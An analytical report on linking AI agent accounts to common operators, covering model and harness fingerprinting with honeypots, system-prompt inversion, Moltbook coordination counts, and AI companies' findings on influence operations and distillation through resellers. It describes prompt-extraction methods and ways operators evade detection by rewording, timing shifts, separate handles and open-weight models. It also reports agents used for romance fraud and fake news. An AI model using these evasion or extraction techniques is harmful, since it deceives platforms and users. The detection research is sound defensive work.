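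A defender can also make agents write something revealing. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up decoy services to attract AI agents that break into computer systems. Before giving an agent the passwords it seeks, a decoy may require a piece of writing, such as a record explaining a change to the system. The researchers compared the character patterns in these texts with samples from known models. Combined with the names agents gave when asked which model they run on, this comparison identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped identify the model.

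The decoys can also identify the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by replacing them with a placeholder, so an agent that tries to log in with the placeholder reveals something about its harness. Using this and similar tests, Pasquini and colleagues picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. A platform could borrow the idea by asking every new agent to write a paragraph on the same subject. It would learn what software the agent runs on, which was the researchers' aim, but not who runs it.

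*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) warns that evidence about a model's family doesn't prove which version is running or which service supplies it. It also cites work showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's characteristic behaviour.

### Recovering the instructions

An agent's instructions are more useful than its model for finding the operator, because the operator often writes them. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, 2024) trained a program to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's answers to ordinary questions, without trying to trick the model into revealing it. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the real prompts. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) also combines several answers to recover the instructions behind them. However, it assumes full access to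 the model's internals, which is realistic only for models anyone can download.

In principle, a platform could reconstruct each agent's instructions from its posts and compare the results. This would be harder than in the published tests, where researchers could question the system as they liked. A platform sees posts written in response to news, messages and memories that it may not know about. A high similarity score means that the reconstruction has nearly the same meaning as the original instructions, but two strangers can easily write instructions that mean the same thing. For example, "You are a cheerful crypto analyst who keeps posts short" would fit many agents. The exact wording, including typing errors and odd rules, would be better evidence of a common source, but a reconstruction can miss it and still score well.

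An agent's writing reveals less about its persona than about its model, but Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier still identified personas with 33% accuracy. Random guessing among the 43 personas would have been right 2.3% of the time. Within a single model, the classifier's accuracy ranged from nine to 22 times chance, so an investigator who compares only agents on the same model can still learn something about their instructions.

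A model given a persona may also be able to recognise text written under that persona. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had a model adopt various personas and asked it, under each one, whether it had written a given text. Whichever persona the text came from, the model was most likely to say yes under that same persona, with an average probability of 0.78. To use this on a platform, an investigator would need a candidate persona and access to the right model.

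These methods would identify agents with the same persona, but an operator of Sybil accounts has good reason to give each a different persona. Different operators can also end up with the same persona by using the same public template.

### Why a shared model says so little

These results lead to the main objection to linking agents by style. Grouping agents that write alike produces false merges when thousands of independent people use one model, and false splits when one operator uses several.

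Roytburg and Ippolito provide direct evidence of both. They ran the same personas on five different models and collected 145,090 posts and comments. For each combination of model and persona, they averaged the word and character counts and found the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases, this was the same model with a different persona. If each persona stood for an operator who used several models, a detector that linked each agent to its nearest neighbour would nearly always link two different operators. The models' recurring phrases help explain this. GLM-4, for example, often used "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", whatever the persona.

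If two accounts run on the same model, the odds that they have one operator are multiplied by 1/p, where p is the fraction of all accounts that run on that model. This assumes that every operator picks one model, with probability proportional to its popularity, and uses it for all its agents. The chance that two accounts both use the model is then p if they have the same operator and p² if they have different operators, and the ratio of the two is 1/p.

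If two accounts use the same model, and that model has a fifth of the market, the odds that they share an operator increase fivefold. In the earlier example of a platform with 100,000 accounts, that raises the odds from about one in a million to one in 200,000. Knowing the harness as well helps a little. With 15 equally popular models and four equally popular harnesses, chosen independently, a match on both multiplies the odds by 60, to about one in 17,000.

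Even this assumes that each operator uses one model for all its agents. If an operator picks each agent's model at random, in proportion to popularity, two of its agents are no more likely to match than two agents run by different operators, so a match is no evidence that one operator runs both. If the operator deliberately gives every agent a different model, a match is evidence that the two agents are not both its own.

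An exception would be an operator that trained a private version of a model and used it for all its agents. If only one account in 10,000 ran on that version, a match would multiply the odds by 10,000. But the classifiers described above choose from a list of known models or families. A classifier trained without examples of the private version would probably assign the operator's agents to the nearest family on the list, grouping them with other operators' agents.

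Genuine users who write with AI help are also at risk of false merges. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) raises the concern that such help pushes people towards a more generic style. The risk may depend on how they use it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that simple measures of style separated AI-written from human text with over 90% accuracy in most conditions, but found no consistent pattern when AI had only edited the text. A person who asks a model to write a complaint from scratch is therefore more likely to sound like the agents than one who asks it to correct the spelling.

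### Facts that only one party knows

Some traces of a shared operator can survive a change of model and style. If an operator gives the same instruction file to agents on three different models, they may all follow the same unusual rule, such as always mentioning a competitor's recall before praising a product. AI companies, which can see these files directly, have found them reused in real operations, but a platform has to infer them from posts.

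Private facts could be even stronger evidence. Suppose an operator's notes wrongly give a water pump a seven-year guarantee, when every public page lists five. Two agents that both write "seven years" probably got the figure from the same notes, even if their writing styles differ. The language-model search that Lermen and colleagues use for people seems well suited to finding such matches, because it compares facts rather than phrasing.

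The evidence is good only while the fact stays private. Once one agent posts it, others can read and repeat it, as ordinary agents repeated campaign stories in the Telegram simulation. An investigator would need to know who posted it first and who could have seen it. An operator can also reduce the risk of being linked by having a language model rewrite the instructions for each agent and by giving each agent only the facts it needs. Rewriting takes almost no effort, but separating the facts takes care, and agents that promote the same product have to know some of the same facts about it.

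In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carry traces of their owners. They compared 10,659 agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood and punctuation. For 37 of these features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher, even after a correction for testing many features. The link persisted among agents whose owners had not written a public description for them.

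The traces were widespread but very faint, with a median correlation of 0.067. With a correlation that low, if one owner scores higher than another on some feature, the chance that the first owner's agent also scores higher is roughly 52%, compared with 50% by chance. The strongest correlation, 0.174 for the use of capital letters, raises this to about 56%. Luo and colleagues point out that even a person's own style correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15 between platforms, and that they had at most ten tweets per owner. Comparing whole texts by meaning gave a somewhat clearer result, with an average similarity of 0.288 between agents and their owners and 0.205 between random pairs. The difference is real on average but far too small to pick out one owner among thousands.

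Disclosed facts look more useful for linking accounts than writing style does. About a third of the agents (34.6%) revealed personal information about their owners that wasn't in their public descriptions, ranging from occupations to health and money problems. Rarer facts help more because fewer owners share them. A dispute over a houseboat's tax bill narrows the candidates much more than a teaching job does.

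Luo and colleagues matched agents to owners but didn't try to match agents of the same owner to each other. Such agents might share more than the Twitter comparison suggests, because they could draw on the same private files. A direct test would take operators who each run several agents, with different models and personas, and measure how often comparing the agents' text correctly links those with the same operator. The test would also need operators who are trying to hide, because the owners on Moltbook had publicly claimed their agents, and many had probably let the agents work with their personal documents for weeks. Someone running Sybil accounts can avoid sharing such documents by starting each agent with an empty folder.

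## Moltbook: counting the people behind a network of AI agents

Luo and colleagues could compare agents with their owners because Moltbook asks a person to claim each agent publicly. Although this should make operators easy to count, published counts range from 17,000 people behind 1.5 million agents to almost exactly one person per agent.

### How an agent joins and what makes it post

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum modelled on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people may only watch.

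An agent registers by sending Moltbook a name and a description. It receives a secret key, which it needs to post, and a link for its owner. In Moltbook's first week, owners followed the link and posted a tweet to prove ownership, as a screenshot on the programmer Simon Willison's blog shows. Moltbook later added an email check. SkillsCat's *Moltbook*, a copy of the site's instructions in a directory of agent add-ons, includes the rule "One bot per X account" (X is Twitter's current name).

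Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that the owner configures an agent through text files. SOUL.md describes its personality, MEMORY.md carries information from one session to the next, and HEARTBEAT.md lists tasks to repeat. Moltbook's instructions tell the agent to add the site to that list.

From then on, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traced changes to these instructions through archived copies. Agents checked in every few hours until 5 February, and every 30 minutes after that.

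Agents with different owners take much of their behaviour from the same Moltbook instruction files. In the instructions, every code example posted to a submolt called "general", which ended up with 63% of all posts, although cryptocurrency spam also contributed to that share. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March, the number of posts fell by about half. An analyst who clusters these agents by behaviour will find many similarities that come from Moltbook rather than from a shared operator.

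### Four counts of different things

In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz compared the number of owners with the number of registered agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of coordination. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of human influence on the site, grouped agents with similar names. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted the agents linked to each X handle.

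| Study | What it counted | Result | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz, to 31 January | Entries in the site's table of owners | About 17,000, for 1.5 million registered agents | Who registered agents that nobody claimed |
| Zhang and colleagues, to 5 February | Agents with at least one of four signs of coordination | 3,734 of about 27,270 (13.7%) | Operators who vary names, texts and hours |
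| Li, to 5 February | Agents in groups of three or more with the same base name | 6,823 of 22,020 (31.0%) | Whether strangers chose the same name |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, to 9 March | X handles linked to more than one agent | 8 of 106,916 (0.01%) | One person with several handles |

### Where the 17,000 comes from

Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire database. The access key was in the site's public code, and nobody had switched on the restrictions that make such a key safe to publish. The "owners" table held the details of just over 17,000 users, including email addresses and X handles. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents at the time, so Wiz calculated an average of 88 agents per owner.

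Three later sources repeat Wiz's count, so they don't confirm it. Fortune (2026) reported 17,000 humans behind the accounts, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* repeated the average of 88 agents per person. Li also cites the figure.

The average of 88 agents per owner is probably misleading, because agents are registered before an owner claims them. Wiz notes that, with no rate limit, a simple loop could register millions of agents. If each owner had claimed only one, about 1.48 million of the registered agents had no owner on record. A few people with scripts could have created most of those, and possibly no one ran close to 88 working agents. Later data from Zerhoudi and colleagues fit this explanation. By 9 March, they had seen about 121,000 agents post or comment, only 8% of 1.5 million.

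However, the one-agent rule may not have applied in January. SkillsCat's copy describes a check that Moltbook introduced on 25 February, so the copy dates from that day or later, and Li writes that at first one account could control hundreds of agents. Wiz published only the average, so we can't tell from its figures whether the rule applied in January.

The database also held the secret key of every agent. Until Moltbook closed the leak on 1 February, anyone who found it could post as any agent, so even a perfect list of owners would not show who wrote a particular post from those first days.

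### One agent per handle

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the handles controlled exactly one agent and concluded that "there are no bot farms and no coordinated multi-agent operators."

Moltbook allows only one agent per handle, so the conclusion doesn't follow. An operator who wants 100 agents has to claim them with 100 handles, and will appear in the data as 100 separate owners. The finding is good evidence that Moltbook enforced its rule, but it is almost no evidence of how many handles each person had.

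The handles give some reason for suspicion, because the median handle had no followers and 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a biography. An operator who opened accounts only to claim agents, or bought them from a reseller, would have handles like these. But a newcomer who joined X because Moltbook required it, or someone who only reads other people's posts, would too.

About 31,000 handles had a picture or a biography. If every blank handle belonged to someone who also owned one of these 31,000, there were at most 31,000 owners instead of 107,000. This assumption is extreme, but the handle data can't rule it out.

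The profile data may also be faulty. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the default picture on a surprisingly high 98.8% of handles. Among the 18,651 owner accounts that Li had examined earlier, only 30.9% had no followers, and 42% had at least ten. Later owners may have used much emptier accounts, or Moltbook may have stored a zero or a blank when it failed to record some profile details, which would make the reported share of blank handles too high.

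Agents' names offer a way to check whether each agent has a different person behind it. Zhang and colleagues found 141 agents called "coalition_node_" followed by a number, almost certainly created by one person or group. If somebody claimed each of these agents under the one-agent rule, the operator needed 141 handles, and counting handles would suggest 141 independent people. Researchers could check whether the handles behind such families of agents have similar names or opening dates. Li found that 6.7% of owner handles consisted of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic account creation.

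### Four signs of coordination

Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as coordinated if it showed any of four signs. They describe these agents as consistent with "puppet clusters" run by the same owner, but the signs differ greatly in what they can show.

The study found 4,300 texts that were posted more than once, for a total of 20,211 posts. The most common was a short command for creating units of a cryptocurrency called CLAW, which 136 agents posted 2,411 times. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a single operation. But anyone who wanted the currency presumably had to post the same command, so the agents could have posted it independently. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that such commands made up 64% of the posts in "general", or more than half a million posts. Two agents repeating a long personal story word for word would be much better evidence of a common source.

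In 301 groups of agents, the names differed only in the number at the end. A run of 141 such names is convincing evidence of a single operator, but only 15 groups had ten or more members. Smaller groups are weaker evidence, because two strangers can easily end up as "Jarvis1" and "Jarvis2" if both want "Jarvis" and it is already taken.

**Self-replies.** The study counted 1,183 agents that commented on their own posts. A self-reply involves only one account, so it can't show that two accounts share an operator. Moltbook's instructions encourage agents to answer comments on their posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues treat agents' absence from their own threads as evidence of a poor social network. If none of these 1,183 agents showed another sign, leaving them out would reduce the total from 3,734 to 2,551 (9.4%).

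Zhang and colleagues divided time into ten-minute windows and recorded when each agent was active. They then used Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between two agents' active windows, as SynchroTrap did for actions. The similarity exceeded 0.5 for 160 pairs.

Requiring more than one sign changes the result drastically. Only 20 agents showed three or more, including families called FloClaw, xmolt and lalala.

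Li's 31% comes from an even looser rule about names. Li removed final numbers and also common endings such as "bot", "ai" and "agent", then grouped agents when at least three shared the remaining name. "LobsterBot", "LobsterAI" and "Lobster7" would form a group. One of the largest groups Li found had 125 agents whose remaining name was "Gpt", which many unrelated people might choose.

The 6,823 agents formed 1,448 groups. Even if each group had a single operator, and every other agent had its own, the 22,020 agents would have 16,645 operators. That is about 1.3 agents per operator, far below 88 agents per person.

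### When a schedule looks like an operator

The most similar pair, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, were both active in 61 ten-minute windows. In three other windows, only one of them was active. That gives a similarity of 61/64, or 0.953. Nine days contain 1,296 such windows, so two agents that were each active in about 62 random windows would share about three.

Agents' active hours aren't random, though, because agents check in on a schedule and their owners are awake at similar times. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

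A shared schedule can link agents run by strangers. Suppose 100 people each run one agent over the same few days. Every agent checks in every 30 minutes and acts at 80% of its check-ins. The exact minute depends on when the owner started the agent, so each agent always acts in the same ten-minute third of every half-hour.

Two agents in the same third of the half-hour are both active in 64% of the possible windows, and at least one is active in 96%. Their similarity is 0.67, above the study's threshold. About 1,650 of the 4,950 pairs would exceed that threshold, and grouping them would produce three clusters of about 33 agents each, even though all 100 agents have different operators.

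A standard comparison with chance shuffles an agent's activity across all windows, which destroys its schedule, so it might not remove these links. A better test would shift one agent's record by one or more half-hours and compare again. Unrelated agents on the same schedule would overlap about as much as before. Two agents that a single program switches on and off would overlap less, because the check-ins they both skip would no longer line up. But the test would miss an operator whose agents decide independently at each check-in whether to post.

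On the real site, check-ins can't have produced many such links by 5 February, because only 160 pairs out of about 372 million passed the threshold. Most agents posted rarely, and the 30-minute interval began only on the last day of the data. The risk is greater for studies that use later data.

The default schedule probably doesn't explain the pair with 61 shared windows either. At one check-in every four hours, an agent would take more than ten days to be active in 64 windows. Unless most of the pair's activity fell on the last day, the two agents followed a busier schedule than the default. One operator most likely ran both from a single program, although two strangers could have copied a script that runs at fixed times. Comparing the agents' posts might help distinguish between these explanations.

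### Was a person prompting the agent?

Li mainly wanted to find out whether people were directing the agents by hand. Moltbook had become famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and wrote manifestos against humanity. An agent that follows its check-ins should post at regular intervals, but one prompted by a person can post at any moment.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.2. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced.

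Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, this rule classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 82% of agents on the site had too few posts to classify. None of the famous themes started with an agent that Li could classify as autonomous.

An agent can also post irregularly without human involvement. Suppose it checks in exactly on time but posts only when it finds something to say, with probability q at each check-in. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − q). It scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three quarters of its check-ins. If it posts at one in ten, it scores 0.95, close to the human-influenced range, even though no person intervened.

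Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, took irregular timing as evidence of automation, because the actions came in rapid bursts. Of the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their data, 99 acted irregularly. One agent acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second between actions.

### What the shutdown can and cannot confirm

Li tested the method using a shutdown. After the database leak, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first, which would confirm that irregular timing indicates human involvement.

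The test has several weaknesses. Every agent, even a fully automated one, needed its owner after the reset, so an early return mainly indicates an attentive owner. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did, which contradicts the main conclusion.

The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days, not counting the shutdown, would score about 1.1 because of the single 44-hour gap, which is enough to class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. If the gap stayed in the data, it would make agents that posted before and soon after the shutdown look irregular even if they otherwise posted regularly.

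The Li paper's results also changed between versions. The 7 February version classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous and found that owners with no followers were more common among the most irregular agents (28.5%) than among the most regular ones (18.3%). The version released five days later, which used more data and stricter rules, classed 15.3% as autonomous and no longer found a link between irregularity and owners with no followers.

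Even a perfect version of this method would not count operators, because it examines one account at a time and its labels don't show whether two agents have the same operator. For example, it would label 100 agents autonomous if one person ran them all on timers, and human-influenced if 100 people each prompted one by hand.

### Four accounts that wrote a third of the comments

A different kind of timing evidence brought Li closer to identifying an operator. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those collected up to 5 February. Nearly all the comments with a usable timestamp came on 5 February.

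At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script that worked through the posts one after another.

A gap of 12 seconds is less remarkable on Moltbook than elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that the median first comment arrived 16 seconds after a post, so independent bots that answer every new post will often comment close together. But these four accounts commented about 12 minutes after a post on average, and unconnected bots would have less reason to comment within seconds of each other after such a delay. Together with the burst on a single day, the timing makes a common script likely.

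Li considers the wording of the comments evidence against a single operator. Comments by the same account had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary agents, so each account's text varied unusually widely. Comments by different accounts among the four had a similarity of 0.160.

These figures are compatible with one operator. If all four accounts took their comments from the same varied source, comments from different accounts would be about as similar as comments from the same account, and they were. But unrelated accounts might also score around 0.16, and Li doesn't report a score for them. The wording therefore doesn't establish that one operator ran all four accounts, especially since many agents run on the same models. Four customers of one commenting service could have left the same traces.

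### The clusters that were easy to find

The clearest clusters on Moltbook belonged to operators who hardly tried to hide them. Whoever created the coalition_node family, for example, numbered the agents. On 31 January, the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts in two spam campaigns, including 4,999 in a single minute. Most contained the slogan "Karma for Karma". 10a Labs attributes both accounts to one likely operator, which seems reasonable given their similar names, shared texts and timing.

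An operator could have avoided these signs with very little effort. Choosing unrelated names takes no extra work, and rewording or delaying posts is as easy here as it was in the Telegram test. The one-agent rule already requires a separate X handle for each agent, so an operator who follows it has done the hardest part before trying to hide anything.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their signals are superficial and may miss more sophisticated coordination. Their 13.7% isn't a safe minimum either, because it includes agents that may only have posted the same command or answered in their own threads. If one operator ran 50 agents, each with its own name, handle, persona and active hours, they wouldn't appear as one operator in any of the four counts. Moltbook could check whether those handles shared email addresses or internet connections, but outside researchers can't see that data,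 and separate addresses wouldn't prove that 50 different people ran the agents.

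## Account networks uncovered by AI companies

Outside researchers could see what agents posted on Moltbook but not who paid for the agents. The company that supplies an agent's language model can see more, because the agent reaches the model through an account with that company, and each request normally includes the agent's instructions and whatever it has to answer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, regularly describe networks of accounts they have banned. Operators used some of these networks to copy the companies' models and others to write material for fake people and fake newspapers.

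### What a model provider sees, and where its view ends

A social platform usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes how the company caught some operations earlier, while people were still choosing targets and drafting texts.

Instruction files are especially revealing. Anthropic found operators who reused the same file of doctrine almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. One user's file laid out a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the recipients of the work. This user also ran about 300 social media accounts. A social media platform could have read every post from those accounts without seeing the file.

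Many operators tell the model who they are. The people behind three Iranian accounts had tried to hide their location, but they repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

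Giving each agent a different persona doesn't remove this kind of evidence, because the operator reveals it outside the personas. But an operator can avoid revealing it just by being discreet, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

Anthropic can't see what happens to material after it leaves its model, so from then on it relies on public sources and other companies, much like an outside researcher. It also can't see what the operator does with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly encountered operators who used several models.

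A network of fake dating apps shows how little one AI provider may learn about an operation. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks as invented singles. A small model from another company suggested replies for hired people, who accounted for about a quarter of the profiles, and a third model edited pictures. Anthropic could read Claude's instructions, but they looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

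Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept coming back to ChatGPT after being banned, and the tip led Anthropic to a user in Kenya who was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

An operator can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. This leaves no prompts, payments or metadata with an AI company, so the company has no records to check if it receives a tip. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises such models. The two Chinese networks in the report had used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI couldn't say why.

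### Thousands of accounts to copy one model

An operator who wants to copy Claude can't switch to another model so easily, because the copying requires Claude's own answers. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and doesn't sell Claude in China.

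Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. Many of these accounts were probably not agents, because a program can send prompts through an account and store the answers without any persona or memory.

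Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence" to a laboratory. It listed the kinds of evidence it used but didn't publish the evidence itself. The table pairs each kind of evidence with an alternative explanation that an investigator would have to rule out.

| Trace | What Anthropic reported | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | Correlations between accounts | Strangers using one reseller or cloud company |
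| Payment methods | DeepSeek's accounts shared some | Strangers using one reseller |
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | Strangers running the same software on a schedule |
| Request metadata | Matches with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Someone imitating those staff |
| Response to news | MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Enthusiasts who always want the latest model |

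The metadata, the information that accompanies a request's text, is the most valuable of these because it led to particular people. Anthropic also used it to trace DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. The other traces can group accounts without identifying their owner. However, Anthropic doesn't explain which details matched, so outsiders can't judge how easily someone could have faked them.

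Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types that reached Claude in different ways. Addresses and payment cards still cost money, as they did for the operators SynchroTrap caught, but a laboratory can pay someone else to supply them.

### When the shared infrastructure belongs to a reseller

The laboratories mostly bought access from resellers, which Anthropic calls proxy services. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

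Anthropic described a larger campaign in September. Between May and July 2026, people affiliated with Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Grouping these accounts by infrastructure could have wrongly merged Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi into one operator. It could also have wrongly split Alibaba into two if its two pools had no addresses or cards in common.

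Anthropic doesn't explain how it tied the second pool to Alibaba. Its description suggests it may have used the timing, since the traffic moved soon after the ban, or the identical text that Alibaba's software added to each request. Alibaba could easily have waited longer or varied the text. It would have been harder to hide what it wanted Claude to do, because the requests had to draw out the abilities it was trying to copy.

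When a reseller is involved, the account may also be the wrong unit to group. Suppose a reseller spreads its customers' requests at random over 5,000 accounts, and ten of the customers send 10,000 requests each. Each of the ten then averages two requests per account and has at least one request in about 86% of the accounts. The average account carries requests from between eight and nine of these customers, so sorting whole accounts cannot separate the customers.

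An investigator would instead have to sort the individual requests. A model provider can try this because it sees the text and metadata of every request. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute such traffic to a specific organisation rather than banning a reseller's accounts one by one.

Resellers also make it less clear who the operator is. The reseller controls the accounts, but the laboratory decides what its own requests are for. According to Anthropic, MiniMax did both, because it had set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. An investigator who treated every reseller as an independent business would have missed MiniMax.

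The service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest the conversations. That is weak evidence. People in China don't need a reseller to use Chinese models, so an ordinary reseller might offer the same selection.

SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them for training. Account clustering cannot identify a laboratory that gets all its material this way, because the laboratory needs no accounts of its own.

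Moonshot's accounts would also have been hard to link by writing style, because their prompts came from many unrelated people, including an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company. Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests from its own customers to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi.

In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of these requests through 5,380 accounts. Each account sent only about six a day, well within what an ordinary user might send. Other laboratories sent far more requests per account, according to Anthropic's September report.

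| Laboratory | Period | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot (forwarded requests) | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

A limit on requests per account might have stopped Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would have had to be absurdly low to stop Moonshot.

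### Fifteen thousand users of one method

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes a similar case. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the activity.

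Users sent an average of four prompts each over the two days, so a single account provided very little evidence, and the pattern was visible only across thousands of accounts.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all of it was related. That caution seems right, because the users shared a method, and unrelated groups can use the same method. Anthropic caught both Moonshot and DeepSeek using the same method on Claude, and outside researchers reported a weakness similar to the one in OpenAI's case in August. The fifteen thousand users could all be one laboratory's accounts, or they could include several laboratories and some curious individuals.

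Readers can't check how OpenAI separated the core cluster from the rest. Johnson notes that the company cited no technical evidence for its attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

### Seventy news sites and one hosting account

An influence operation may need only one account with an AI company. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, was behind a network that Anthropic labels GTG-54002 (GTG for Generative Threat Group). The agency used a single Claude account to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The sites had about 70 matching X accounts, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles and spread them.

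Grouping the sites by opinion would have failed to link them, because the network supported whichever side was paying and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

The best evidence was that all the sites ran behind a single hosting deployment, which tied them to one customer account. A shared account is much stronger evidence than a shared internet address, because thousands of strangers can use the same hosting company but they rarely share an account. One exception would be a web designer who manages sites for many clients. To remove this trace, the agency would have needed to open and maintain separate hosting accounts for its 70 sites, which is tedious but not very expensive.

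The dates were also suspicious. The agency had registered the domains within a ten-week period in mid-2025, and most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July of that year. An operator can avoid this by preparing months ahead or buying older accounts, but either takes more time or money than rewording an article.

On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. This is the weakest trace on its own, since newspapers that use the same news agency do this too. It is also the easiest to remove, as in the Telegram test.

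The hosting evidence covers the websites but not the commenting accounts. These accounts seem to belong to the network because they appeared at the same time, promoted its articles, and in many cases had AI-generated profile photos. But a seller of fake accounts could also have supplied them to other customers, so this part of the cluster is less certain.

None of this evidence identifies the agency's clients. Anthropic suspects that one or more of them had a stake in the Congolese conflict, partly because of what it calls a heavy focus on the country, but it couldn't confirm who they were. The 318 articles about Congo made up less than 4% of the total, although many of the X accounts' early followers were fake personas tied to the country.

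### One person with 29 accounts, and many people with one agent

In a case from Malaysia, a user linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, had Claude build dashboards for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts. The dashboards are direct evidence of common control, even if the accounts had nothing else in common, so Anthropic had less need to infer the network from behaviour. X would have had to find the connection from the accounts' activity.

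However, BBS sold access to the platform, so as with a reseller, finding out who controls the accounts doesn't reveal which customer wanted a particular post.

A user in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A program called fake_news_3.py requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches, which is three to four per account on average.

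An investigator who counted accounts would have seen 29 customers, each with a modest workload. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly what connected them, but the unusual batch format was a conspicuous link. The user could have removed it by varying the batch sizes. A format like this can also link unrelated people who use the same program. In another Anthropic case, an operator was preparing a course to teach its workflow to others.

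Anthropic knew a good deal about this user but much less about where the stories were published. It found matching videos on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels, but couldn't identify which channels had published the entire output. A social platform would have seen the channels but not known who was behind them.

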